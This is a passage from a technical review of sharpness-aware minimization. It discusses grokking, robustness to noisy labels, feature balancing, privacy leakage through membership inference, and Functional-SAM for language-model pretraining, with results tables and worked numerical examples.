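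The SAM-only runs may also have failed partly because of rounding errors. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that once a network fits all its training examples, training without weight decay mostly scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. Eventually the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, the gradient for that class becomes zero and learning stalls. When they replaced softmax with a function that avoids this error, networks grokked without weight decay. Harwani's SAM-only runs also used softmax without weight decay, so some might have generalised with a numerically more accurate loss or longer training.

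Adding SAM to weight decay usually made networks generalise sooner. It worked best for one-layer networks on addition modulo 97, where SAM with ρ = 1 cut the average wait from 11,169 epochs to 2,798. The median speed-up over matching seeds was 4.0. Increasing ρ tended to help until it reached 1.25, where the speed-up fell to 2.5. SAM computes two gradients per step, so cutting epochs fourfold only about halves the computation. For the two-layer networks, the best median speed-ups were 2.0 and 1.6, so SAM did not reduce computation there. Harwani found a similar relationship between ρ and speed on image and text tasks, but did not isolate the cause of generalisation on those tasks.

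SAM probably did not save time by making the networks flatter. In the one-layer networks, adding SAM to weight decay gave a higher final λmax than weight decay alone at 17 of the 18 combinations of radius and modulus. Flatness earlier in training could still have mattered, since these measurements cover only the end of training.

### Weight length and stability

One explanation for the role of weight decay is that generalising solutions have shorter weight vectors. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed that training loss is low whenever the weight vector is long enough, but test loss is low only at intermediate lengths. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data while test loss is still high, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights towards lengths where test loss is low.

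Harwani made this precise for the hand-built memorising and generalising networks for x₁x₂. At the same scale r, both have the same trace, but their squared weight lengths differ:

memorising: n(A_d r² + 1/r²)

generalising: 2^C(A_C r² + 1/r²)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs, C is the number of inputs that the generalising network uses, and A_k stands for k + (k − 1)². The generalising network is shorter when

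n > 2^C(A_C r² + 1/r²) / (A_d r² + 1/r²)

The memorising network needs new neurons for every example, while the generalising network reuses the same four. With d = 15, r = 2, C = 2 and 100 examples, the squared lengths are 84,425 for the memorising network and 49 for the generalising one. Weight decay can therefore distinguish between the two solutions, which the trace cannot do.

To explain the speed-up, Harwani looked at when each algorithm can stay near the memorising solution. All of that solution's non-zero curvatures are equal to

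λ = (r² + (d + 1)/r²) / n

Gradient descent with learning rate η stays nearby if ηλ < 2. SAM moves away if ηλ(1 + γλ) > 2, where γ is proportional to ρ. Both conditions hold when

(√(1 + 8γ/η) − 1) / (2γ) < λ < 2/η

Suppose η = 0.5 and γ = 1, so the window runs from 1.56 to 4. At r = 2, the memorising network has λ = 0.08 and is stable under both algorithms. Weight decay favours a smaller r because the network can compute the same function with a shorter weight vector. The vector's squared length reaches its minimum of about 2,900 at r = 0.26, where λ is 2.3. This is inside the window, so gradient descent would stay near this solution but SAM would leave it.

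This argument explains why SAM might leave a memorising solution sooner, but not why it would then settle on the rule. At the same r, the generalising network's λmax is at least as high as the memorising network's. SAM therefore destabilises the generalising network whenever it destabilises the memorising one, unless the two networks differ in scale.

The window may also be far from the conditions in the experiments. Harwani trained the transformers with a learning rate of 0.001, which with γ = 1 would put the window between about 44 and 2,000. The memorising network with the shortest weights had λ = 2.3, which is below that window, so it would be stable under both algorithms. This comparison is rough because the transformers used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and because the theory assumes squared loss.

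Weight length does not fully explain grokking either. In Prieto and colleagues' runs without weight decay, the weights grew substantially while the networks generalised. Harwani limits the claim about weight length to AdamW and SAM, noting that another optimiser has produced generalising networks with much longer weights.

Dividing Harwani's average λmax by the average of λmax over squared weight length also gives a rough estimate of squared weight length. For one-layer networks on addition modulo 113, the estimate is about 4,700 without regularisation, 4,400 with weight decay, and 1,300 with weight decay and SAM at ρ = 0.5. The first two are surprisingly close, given that only the networks with weight decay generalised. The third suggests that SAM may speed up grokking by helping weight decay shorten the weights.

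### Low curvature from confident outputs

The unregularised networks also had a lower λmax than the networks with weight decay in all four combinations of network and modulus. In the one-layer networks on addition modulo 113, the difference was about 26-fold. A memorising network can therefore look flatter than a generalising one even without SAM.

A likely reason is that confident outputs reduce the curvature of the softmax loss, and weight decay limits confidence. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) measured how far the correct class's logit exceeds the other logits combined. After memorisation, this margin levelled off with weight decay but kept growing without it. Some of the flatness in Harwani's memorising networks may therefore reflect growing logits rather than a different kind of solution.

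The relative-flatness proxy ranks the one-layer networks differently. On addition modulo 113, it was 9.2 with weight decay and 48 without regularisation, so the generalising networks were flatter by this measure, as Han and colleagues would expect. But the network trained with SAM alone at ρ = 0.01 had a value of 8.8 and did not generalise. The proxy also depends on confidence. In a two-class classifier, doubling the last layer's weights can raise the gap between the logits from 10 to 20, which lowers the proxy by a factor of about 5,500 without changing any prediction.

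The very large sharpness values for two-layer networks with weight decay are harder to interpret. On addition modulo 97, four of the five runs passed 99 per cent validation accuracy at some point, but average final accuracy was only 82 per cent. Some networks had evidently become unstable after generalising, so their final sharpness may not be that of a stable solution. Barron and colleagues found that rounding errors in the standard loss can cause repeated spikes during training with weight decay, which could explain the instability.

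### Whether flatness is necessary or sufficient

Harwani's SAM-only runs show that a low λmax or a low proxy value is not enough for generalisation. In the two-layer networks trained on addition modulo 97, SAM with ρ = 0.5 cut λmax about 4,000-fold compared with no regularisation, while validation accuracy fell from 34.5 to 29.8 per cent. This would be a Goodhart failure if the training losses were comparable, but equal training accuracy does not guarantee comparable losses.

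The theory behind relative flatness requires the features of the training examples to represent the data well, in addition to flatness. Han and colleagues found that this representativeness improved only as validation accuracy rose. They do not claim that flatness is sufficient, so a flat network that memorises is consistent with their view. Such a network is still a problem for anyone who trains for flatness, because SAM does not ensure that the features are representative.

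Sharp networks that generalise would refute the claim that flatness is necessary for generalisation. Harwani's one-layer networks trained with both weight decay and SAM at ρ = 0.5 may be examples, since they had perfect validation accuracy and a sharpness proxy more than 30 times that of the unregularised networks. This counts against the claim for the measure Han and colleagues used, unless the networks were simply less confident. A fairer comparison would match the networks' confidence before measuring their sharpness.

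*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* provides separate evidence that generalisation does not require flatness. It measures how far the weights can move in random directions before the training loss passes a threshold, and uses these distances to estimate the volume of the region around a solution. During grokking on modular arithmetic, this volume shrank steadily, so the network moved from a flat minimum to a sharp one.

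Theories of grokking disagree about whether the memorising or the generalising solution should be flatter. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) argues that the arithmetic rule depends on precisely tuned waves that small changes to the weights would disrupt, whereas there are many ways to memorise. The introduction to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes the opposite account, in which generalising solutions occupy more of the weight space but training is slow to reach them. Both accounts could be partly right, because many separate sharp solutions can together take up more space than a few flat ones.

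## Gains from SAM on noisy labels and hard-to-learn features

SAM helps image classifiers resist memorising wrong labels, though SAM alone did not stop small transformers from memorising modular arithmetic. SAM's largest reported gains come from training sets with many wrong labels. Several studies explain these gains, and some of SAM's effects on the features a network learns, without relying on the flatness of the final network.

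### Training on wrong labels

Foret and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 20 to 80 per cent of CIFAR-10's training images and left the test labels correct. They trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs and compared SAM with ordinary training, with mixup, and with published results for methods designed for noisy labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
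|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.8 | 68.8 | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| SAM | 95.1 | 93.4 | 90.5 | 77.9 |
| SAM, then retraining on the labels it predicts | 95.4 | 94.2 | 91.8 | 79.9 |
| Mixup | 93.0 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 70.2 |
| MentorMix (published result) | 95.6 | 94.2 | 91.3 | 81.0 |

SAM beat every specialised method in the comparison except MentorMix, which is much more complex. Training a new network on the first network's predictions closed most of the gap with MentorMix.

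The size of SAM's lead depends heavily on when one measures accuracy. With 80 per cent of labels wrong, SAM led ordinary training by 52 points in the table but by only 1.6 points in Kwon and colleagues' experiment, which used the highest accuracy reached during each run. If the table's figures come from the end of training, most of the 52 points may come from the drop in ordinary training's accuracy after its peak.

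These gains are also poor evidence that flatness itself helps. A network that fits wrong labels has memorised the errors, so SAM may help by fitting the training set less completely, as it may have done with the MLP-Mixer on ImageNet.

### Why accuracy peaks early

With noisy labels, test accuracy usually peaks partway through training and then falls. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, argue that the sharpness of the final minimum cannot explain SAM's higher peak, because the peak comes before training reaches that minimum. Even when a problem has only one minimum, one algorithm can pass through better solutions than another on the way to it.

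The peak arises because networks learn correct labels first. Early in training, the correctly labelled examples are in the majority and push the weights in a consistent direction, so their loss falls quickly. Their gradients then shrink, while those of the mislabelled examples stay large. The mislabelled examples come to dominate the updates, and the network starts to memorise them.

SAM delays this takeover in logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with the two-class version of the softmax loss. Let x be an input, t its label (1 or −1) and w the weights. The margin, t(w · x), is positive when the classifier agrees with the label. The example's gradient is −tx multiplied by

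σ(−margin) = 1/(1 + e^margin)

which is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. This factor determines how hard the example pulls on the weights. Baek and colleagues studied the version of SAM that computes a separate perturbation for each example (m = 1). The perturbation lowers every margin by ρ‖x‖, so the factor becomes σ(−margin + ρ‖x‖).

The effect is easy to see with ρ = 1 and two examples whose inputs have length 1. The first is correctly labelled, and the classifier already fits it with a margin of 3. The second has a wrong label that the classifier disagrees with, so its margin is −1.

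| Example | Margin | Pull, ordinary training | Pull, SAM | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 2.5 times |
| Wrong label | −1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 1.2 times |

The mislabelled example has about 15 times as much influence on training as the correct one under ordinary training, and about 7 times as much under SAM. Baek and colleagues proved that, among inputs of the same length, SAM always increases the influence of low-loss examples by a larger factor than that of high-loss examples. As ρ grows without limit, the influence of every example becomes equal, so the correctly labelled majority outweighs the mislabelled examples.

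They tested this on 500 artificial examples with 1,000 input dimensions, only one of which carried information about the class. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, peak accuracy rose steadily as they increased ρ from 0 to 0.18. Using a single perturbation for the whole training set hardly helped unless ρ was enormous, because a shared perturbation does not consistently favour low-loss examples. With a very large ρ, the shared version ended training with a lower Hessian trace but also lower test accuracy. They found no correlation between the trace and accuracy in this setting.

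The same constant reduction in margin makes sharpness with m = 1 uninformative in linear classifiers. SAM's benefit here comes instead from the order in which the classifier fits its examples.

### What the perturbation changes in deep networks

In a deep network, an example's gradient is the product of two terms. One is the pull described above, which depends on the network's output. The other is the Jacobian, which lists how much the output changes with each weight. SAM's perturbation changes both terms in a deep network, but it cannot change the Jacobian in a linear classifier, where the Jacobian is just the input.

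Baek and colleagues separated the effects of the two terms by building hybrid algorithms that compute one term at the perturbed weights and the other at the original weights. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of labels wrong and no augmentation, and recorded the best test accuracy during training.

| Training | Best test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.5 |
| SAM's effect on the pull only | 54.1 |
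| SAM's effect on the Jacobian only | 69.2 |
| SAM | 69.5 |
| Ordinary, with penalties on activations and last-layer weights | 60.8 |

The Jacobian accounts for nearly all of the gain. SAM also increased the pull of correctly labelled examples more than that of mislabelled ones, but removing this effect reduced the gain by only 0.3 points. This result contradicts an earlier analysis by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, which attributed SAM's robustness in neural networks to the change in pull.

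Baek and colleagues analysed a network with two linear layers to find out what the Jacobian term does. The first layer turns the input x into activations z, and the output is v · z, where v holds the last layer's weights. Computing the Jacobian at the perturbed weights adds two terms to the update, one that shrinks z and one that shrinks v. The result is close to ordinary training with a penalty on the lengths of both. In the ResNet-18, SAM also made the final activations and last-layer weights much smaller.

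Smaller activations and weights keep the output small, which indirectly limits the influence of wrong labels. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class an output of 5 on two examples, one of which has the wrong label. The loss gradient with respect to the output is e⁵, or about 148, times as large for the mislabelled example as for the other. If the outputs are 2, it is about 7 times as large.

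Adding these penalties to ordinary training recovered about half of SAM's 17-point lead. The abstract of *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* describes less compute-intensive alternatives of this kind as largely recovering SAM's benefits, which overstates this result. With correct labels, SAM led ordinary training by 8 points and the penalties added only about 1 point, so most of SAM's benefit on clean data must come from something else.

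### Balancing easy and hard features

SAM can also change which features a network learns when several predict the label. Ordinary training tends to rely on the simplest feature that works, which is called simplicity bias. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found that SAM learns the harder features better.

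In Springer and colleagues' toy model, each input has four coordinates. The first two contain an easy feature, for which a straight line separates the classes. The other two contain a hard one, in which the classes form interlocking spirals. Either feature alone predicts the label perfectly. The network computes one number from each feature separately, Φ_easy and Φ_hard, and outputs v_easy Φ_easy + v_hard Φ_hard. They used a simplified SAM that perturbs only v_easy and v_hard but still updates all the weights.

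Ordinary training and simplified SAM both classified the data perfectly, but ordinary training learned the spiral poorly. With simplified SAM, the error in classifying from Φ_hard alone fell as ρ increased.

The perturbation moves each last-layer weight in the direction that hurts the prediction most, so it mainly weakens the feature that contributes most. For example, suppose both last-layer weights are 1, the label is positive, Φ_easy = 3 and Φ_hard = 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, the perturbation lowers v_easy to 0.51 and v_hard to only 0.92. This has two effects on the update:

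- The output falls from 3.5 to about 2, so the example pulls about four times as hard. Examples that the easy feature already handles therefore keep contributing to training.
- The gradient for each feature is proportional to its last-layer weight, so the update now favours the hard feature.

Together, these effects make the update to the hard feature 3.8 times as large as in ordinary training, and the update to the easy feature 2.1 times as large. Springer and colleagues also added each effect to ordinary training separately. Each improved the spiral feature by a similar amount, and the two together matched simplified SAM.

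They then tested full SAM on four image datasets with two labelled features each. Hair colour is correlated with gender in CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, and bird type is correlated with background in Waterbirds. The other two datasets join a handwritten digit from MNIST to either a photograph from CIFAR-10 or a picture of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. To measure how well a network had learned a feature, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on its last-layer representation. The probe's data contained every combination of the two features equally often, so the probe could not predict one feature from the other.

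| Dataset | Test error, ordinary / SAM (%) | Easy-feature probe error, ordinary / SAM (%) | Hard-feature probe error, ordinary / SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 4.7 / 4.3 | 10.9 / 8.7 | 20.9 / 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | 5.2 / 4.6 | 11.7 / 7.8 | 21.8 / 19.7 |
| CIFAR–MNIST | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 12.7 / 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST–MNIST | 0.5 / 0.0 | 5.8 / 0.3 | 11.6 / 10.5 |

Test error doesn't measure much of this benefit. On CIFAR–MNIST, both networks classify almost every test image correctly because the digit alone is enough to identify the class, but SAM's network also represents the photograph better. That would matter if the digits later stopped matching the photographs.

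The results only partly fit the balancing account. If SAM mainly helped neglected features, the hard feature should improve more than the easy one. That happened on CelebA and CIFAR–MNIST, but on the other two datasets the easy feature improved more. The results vary considerably between the four runs, especially for the easy feature on Fashion-MNIST–MNIST and the hard one on Waterbirds. Springer and colleagues found that SAM weighted examples more evenly on CelebA and Waterbirds, but they could not directly check whether it also shifted updates towards the hard feature, because real networks spread each feature over many layers.

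### The order in which features grow

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, give a mathematical account of a related effect. They studied two-layer diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own coefficient. With one training example whose coordinates are μ₁ < μ₂ < …, and after rescaling time to simplify the equations, coefficient j grows under SAM at the rate

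2μ_j(1 − ρμ_j/n)

where n is the length of the gradient without the factor that depends on the loss. The length n grows with the weights. Ordinary gradient descent corresponds to ρ = 0, so the coefficient of the largest coordinate always grows fastest.

Suppose the coordinates are 1 and 2, and ρ = 1. When n is 2.5, the growth rates are 1.2 for the smaller coordinate and 0.8 for the larger. When n reaches 10, they are 1.8 and 3.2. SAM therefore amplifies the minor feature faster at first and the major one faster later.

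This happens only for an intermediate range of starting weights. If the weights start too small, SAM shrinks them all towards zero and learns nothing, and if they start large enough, the major feature dominates from the beginning. In the intermediate range, a minor coefficient can temporarily be more than ten times the largest coordinate's coefficient. But if the loss goes to zero and the coefficients settle into a direction, they settle into the same one as under gradient descent. As with noisy labels, a comparison made only at the end of training would miss the effect.

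Minor features are not necessarily useful. Moon and colleagues found that SAM emphasised faint and background pixels more than gradient descent did in a convolutional network trained on MNIST, and a digit's background is unlikely to help much in identifying the digit. "Minor" here means small in the input, whereas the hard features in Springer and colleagues' experiments had complicated shapes.

### Low-rank features and normalisation layers

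*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) finds that SAM also makes representations simpler. As Baek and colleagues summarise it, the paper shows that SAM shrinks the activations of a two-layer ReLU network, which biases them towards low rank. Low-rank features vary in only a few independent directions, even if the layer has many neurons.

This could be compatible with the evidence that SAM learns more diverse features, although the two seem to conflict. A network needs only two directions to represent two binary features, so it could represent both of them better while dropping directions that carry little information. Springer and colleagues probed only two features per dataset, so we can't tell from their results how many others SAM kept.

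*Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (Müller, Rolnick and colleagues, 2023) challenges flatness more directly. Normalisation layers standardise their inputs, multiply them by a learned scale and add a learned shift. These scales and shifts typically make up about 0.1 per cent of a network's weights. Müller and colleagues applied SAM's perturbation only to them, but still updated every weight.

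| Network and data | Ordinary (%) | SAM, all weights perturbed (%) | SAM, normalisation layers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 72.8 | 75.1 | 75.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 84.2 |
| Small vision transformer (ViT-S), CIFAR-100 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Tiny vision transformer (ViT-T), CIFAR-100 | 63.8 | 64.7 | 69.8 |
| Tiny vision transformer (ViT-T), CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 92.2 |

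Perturbing only the normalisation layers, a thousandth of the weights, gave higher accuracy than perturbing all of them, especially in the transformers. The advantage disappeared for ResNet-56 with stronger augmentation, and on ImageNet the best result, 78.14 per cent, came from a variant that perturbed every weight. Other ways of choosing so few weights did not work as well, so the normalisation layers seem to have a special role.

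Müller and colleagues report that the restricted version reduces sharpness less than full SAM does. If a method can reduce sharpness less and still improve accuracy more, the amount of flattening does not determine the benefit. Their conclusion is more cautious, that reduced sharpness may not be the only cause of SAM's gains.

This result can also be read in favour of flatness. In a ReLU network, raising a neuron's scale and shift by 10 per cent has the same effect as raising all its outgoing weights by 10 per cent. A perturbation of two numbers can therefore change the function as much as a coordinated change to hundreds of weights. Perturbing only the normalisation layers may target flatness in directions that matter for the function, and λmax over all the weights could miss this flatness.

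### A privacy cost

SAM can improve test accuracy, but it also reveals more about the training data, which its users may not notice. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a network's outputs to guess whether a particular example was in its training set. A correct guess can itself be harmful, for instance if the training set contains patients with a certain illness. The extra leakage is surprising because these attacks usually exploit overfitting, and SAM generalises better.

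Kim, Agrawal and colleagues found the opposite in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023). The table shows results for a simple attack that classifies an example as training data if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

| Dataset | Test accuracy, ordinary / SAM (%) | Attack accuracy, ordinary / SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 81.6 | 77.2 / 79.1 |
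| CIFAR-10 | 96.0 / 96.7 | 59.4 / 61.6 |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 85.5 / 85.5 | 66.8 / 67.3 |
| Texas-100 (medical) | 50.8 / 51.3 | 65.2 / 66.6 |
| EyePACS (medical) | 73.7 / 75.4 | 73.4 / 77.1 |

A stronger attack trains many similar networks to learn how each example's score changes when that example is in the training set. When allowed to wrongly flag only one in a thousand examples from outside the training set, this attack identified 12.5 per cent of CIFAR-10's training examples under SAM and 8.8 per cent under ordinary training.

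Kim and colleagues also built an optimiser to find sharp minima. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the accuracy of the confidence attack to 59.7 per cent, but it also lowered test accuracy to 76.1 per cent. This suggests a link between flatness and leakage, although the networks it trained may also have fitted their training examples less closely, which would make those examples harder to identify.

They suggest that SAM learns more from unusual examples, such as white tigers in a class of mostly orange ones. They scored each CIFAR-100 training image by how much including it in training raised the chance of classifying it correctly. Under SAM, more images had moderate scores, but they did not shift towards the highest scores, which are typical of pure noise. SAM's gains in test accuracy came mostly from unusual images that depended on a few similar training images, while ordinary training did slightly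 better on typical ones. The comparison used published scores for ordinary training and newly computed ones for SAM, so other differences in training could have contributed.

This account may explain how SAM can resist wrong labels yet memorise more. An unusual but correctly labelled image of a tiger shares a pattern with a few other images, whereas a randomly mislabelled image does not. Moon and colleagues suggest that SAM may pick up such patterns because it amplifies minor features early.

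SAM also makes outputs on unseen examples less variable. Ordinary networks are extremely confident about some images they have never seen, which leads an attacker to mistake them for training images. Kim and colleagues proved that lower variance helps the attacker in a linear model that fits its training data exactly. For example, suppose outputs on unseen data are normally distributed around 0, and the attacker labels an example as training data if its output is above 2 or below −2. Reducing the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1 cuts the share of unseen examples mislabelled from 18 to 5 per cent, while outputs on training examples stay the same. The proof represents SAM as a penalty on directions of high curvature and does not analyse the actual algorithm.

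### Alternatives to flatness, or ways it works

These effects could explain SAM's gains instead of flatness, or they could be how flatness produces those gains. The second reading is plausible because the same perturbation lowers sharpness and changes the features. In Baek and colleagues' two-layer linear network, one part of an example's curvature is p(1 − p)J², where p is the probability of its label and J is the length of the Jacobian. For an input x, J² = ‖z‖² + ‖x‖²‖v‖², so shrinking the activations z and last-layer weights v reduces J.

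However, smaller outputs also make the network less confident, which raises p(1 − p). Suppose both z and v shrink enough to reduce a correctly classified example's output from 5 to 2. J² falls by 60 per cent, but p(1 − p) rises almost 16-fold, so this part of the curvature becomes about six times as large. Shrinking z and v to limit the influence of wrong labels can therefore make the loss sharper at the examples the network already fits.

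For noisy labels, the evidence favours an explanation other than flatness. SAM's benefit appears long before training reaches a minimum. Wen and colleagues found that SAM with m = 1 lowers the trace of the Hessian, but this does not support the flatness explanation here, because a lower trace did not go with higher accuracy in the linear experiments.

It is less clear whether SAM's gain on clean data depends on flatness. The penalties that recovered half of the noisy-label gain recovered only about an eighth of the clean-data gain, and neither the feature-balancing nor the normalisation experiments held sharpness fixed while changing the features. Springer and colleagues' interventions could help do this because they reproduce the simplified SAM's effect on features without perturbing the weights. If networks trained that way learned the spiral equally well but stayed sharp, flatness would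 be unnecessary for the better features.

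## Language-model pretraining, where SAM lowers sharpness but not validation loss

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. SAM makes these models flatter without improving their predictions. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) compared SAM with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*. In a model with 23.9 million weights, sharpness (λmax) was 10.61 with AdamW and 2.71 with SAM, but validation loss was slightly higher with SAM, at 3.71 compared with 3.69. They argue that SAM mostly changed the statistics of the model's logits, which can lower sharpness without improving the function, and they built a version of SAM that avoids this.

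### How close this comes to a Goodhart failure

The best radius for plain SAM was zero, which is ordinary training. But the smallest non-zero radius tested was 0.1, and a smaller one might have done no harm, as in Mastromichalakis's fine-tuning experiments.

Validation perplexity rose only slightly, from 40.0 to 40.9. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The lack of any improvement despite a fourfold fall in λmax is stronger evidence than this small rise. Singh and colleagues report that SAM often made language models worse even with twice the computation of ordinary training.

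The result counts as a Goodhart failure only if the two models' training losses are also comparable. Pretraining normally uses each piece of text only once, so the loss on a new training batch measures performance on unseen text. If that was the case here, the training losses also differed by only about 0.02, and the result meets this condition.

Single-pass training also leaves almost no generalisation gap to close. SAM's gains in image classification and in Bahri and colleagues' fine-tuning of T5 came on training sets small enough for a network to overfit. In pretraining, a method has to help the model learn more from each batch, and it is not obvious why flatness would.

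### Two parts of the Hessian

A model's weights affect the loss only through its logits, so the loss can curve for two reasons. Let z be the logits, J the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights, and r the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For the softmax loss, r is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀr. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

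H = JᵀSJ + Σ r_k ∇²z_k

where the sum runs over the logits and S is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to them. The first term is the Gauss–Newton part. It treats the logits as straight-line functions of the weights, so all of its curvature comes from the softmax loss. The second is the functional part, which contains the curvature of the logits themselves.

In a two-class model whose logit difference is w₁w₂, with both weights equal to 1, the correct class has probability 0.731. The Gauss–Newton part has eigenvalues 0.393 and 0, and the functional part has eigenvalues 0.269 and −0.269. The curvature is 0.393 − 0.269 = 0.124 in the direction that raises both weights together, and 0 + 0.269 = 0.269 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. λmax is therefore 0.269 and comes entirely from the functional part, although that part contributes nothing to the trace.

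The functional part vanishes when a model fits every example exactly, because r is then zero, so much theoretical work drops it. A language model cannot fit its text exactly, because a sentence can usually continue in several ways. At a loss of 3.69, the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens is only about 2.5 per cent.

### Lower curvature through confidence

For two classes, S reduces to p(1 − p), which is the same whichever class is correct.

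| Probability of the favoured class | p(1 − p) | Loss if the prediction is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

If J stays the same, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the Gauss–Newton curvature ninefold, but it also doubles the loss if the prediction is wrong. A sharpness measure dominated by this curvature can therefore improve while the predictions get worse.

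However, SAM does not simply minimise p(1 − p). On a single two-class example, its change to r always moves the model faster towards the given label, so it would not make the model more confident in an answer that contradicts the label. The model can still become overconfident when the same context has several possible continuations.

Suppose one token follows a phrase 60 per cent of the time and another follows it 40 per cent of the time. Ordinary logistic regression settles at the correct probability, 0.6. Suppose SAM, with a separate perturbation for each example, lowers every margin by 1. The pulls then balance when

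0.6 × σ(1 − z) = 0.4 × σ(1 + z)

where z is the logit difference in favour of the more common token and σ is the logistic function. The solution is z = 0.73, which gives a probability of 0.675. The average loss rises from 0.673 to 0.685.

The same effect helps linear classifiers with noisy labels, because discounting minority labels is useful when they are errors. But minority continuations in text are real, so a good model should give them their proper probability. SAM usually computes one perturbation for a whole group of examples, which would probably weaken the effect.

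Singh and colleagues argue for the confidence effect from the formula for the Hessian and did not measure how confident their models were. Their evidence that the Gauss–Newton part matters comes instead from SAM's updates. To first order in ρ, the gradient SAM uses is

g + (ρ/‖g‖) × (Gg + Fg)

where g is the ordinary gradient, G the Gauss–Newton part and F the functional part. The term Gg is the logit route to lower sharpness, and Fg is the functional route. In the language models, the logit route dominated SAM's correction. In vision, the functional route had a larger share, which could explain why the same algorithm helps image networks.

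### Functional-SAM and preconditioned SAM

The repair follows from writing SAM's gradient at the perturbed weights as a product, J(w + ε)ᵀ r(w + ε). Functional-SAM evaluates only the Jacobian at the perturbed weights and keeps r from the original ones:

Functional-SAM gradient = J(w + ε)ᵀ r(w)

In practice, the first pass computes r and the perturbation. The second pass runs at the perturbed weights but backpropagates the saved r instead of computing a new one.

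The table compares the possible combinations for the two-weight model above, with ρ = 0.1. The perturbation lowers both weights from 1 to 0.929, and the last column gives the size of the resulting gradient for each weight.

| Update | J computed at | r computed at | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | w | w | 0.269 |
| Logit route only | w | w + ε | 0.297 |
| Functional-SAM | w + ε | w | 0.250 |
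| SAM | w + ε | w + ε | 0.276 |

The logit route enlarges the step towards higher confidence and the functional route shortens it. Under SAM the two effects nearly cancel, with the logit route slightly stronger. This agrees with Baek and colleagues' analysis of noisy labels, in which the Jacobian term kept activations and last-layer weights small. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* that Baek and colleagues' hybrid, which keeps only SAM's effect on the Jacobian, is the same method as Functional-SAM.

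Preconditioned SAM changes the perturbation instead. AdamW divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its gradient. SAM's perturbation ignores these estimates, so it goes mostly to the weights with the largest gradients. Preconditioned SAM scales the perturbation in the way AdamW scales the step:

ε ∝ M⁻¹g

where M is a diagonal matrix of the running estimates. If two weights have gradients of 10 and 1 and those are their typical sizes, 99 per cent of the squared length of SAM's perturbation goes to the first weight. The preconditioned perturbation moves both equally.

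Scaling down the steepest directions should weaken the logit route, because the Hessian's largest eigenvalues tend to come from its Gauss–Newton part. Functional-SAM can also use the preconditioned perturbation, which combines the two changes.

### Results up to 1.2 billion weights

Singh and colleagues tested the methods on models with 23.9 million to 1.2 billion weights. Some runs used a fixed number of steps, and others followed the "Chinchilla" rule, which increases the amount of text in proportion to the number of weights. At an equal number of steps, the new methods had lower validation loss than both AdamW and plain SAM, and the combination did better than Functional-SAM alone.

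The gains are modest. At the largest size, validation loss was 2.61 with the repaired method and 2.63 with AdamW (perplexities of 13.6 and 13.9). Training was also less reliable at this size, and some runs failed with NaN values.

The comparison favours the new methods because they compute two gradients per step. AdamW could use the same computation to train for twice as many steps on twice as much text, which would probably lower its loss by more than 0.02. The Functional-SAM results therefore show that sharpness-based training can help a language model learn, but not that it is a good use of computation.

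At 23.9 million weights, the combined method had a higher λmax than plain SAM, but a lower trace and a lower validation loss. This would fit the earlier evidence from ImageNet that average flatness matters more than flatness in the steepest direction.

The pattern did not hold at 117.9 million weights. Plain SAM had the lowest λmax and trace of all the methods, but its validation loss was higher than AdamW's. Someone choosing between these models by either measure would therefore have picked SAM over the better model trained with AdamW.

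### The same two parts in image networks

An earlier study from the same group seems to conflict with this. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, added different curvature penalties to the training loss of image networks. Penalising the trace of the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.6 points. Penalising the trace of the full Hessian, or adding random noise to the weights, helped little. The Gauss–Newton part was therefore the better target in vision, although it seems to be the source of SAM's failure in language models.

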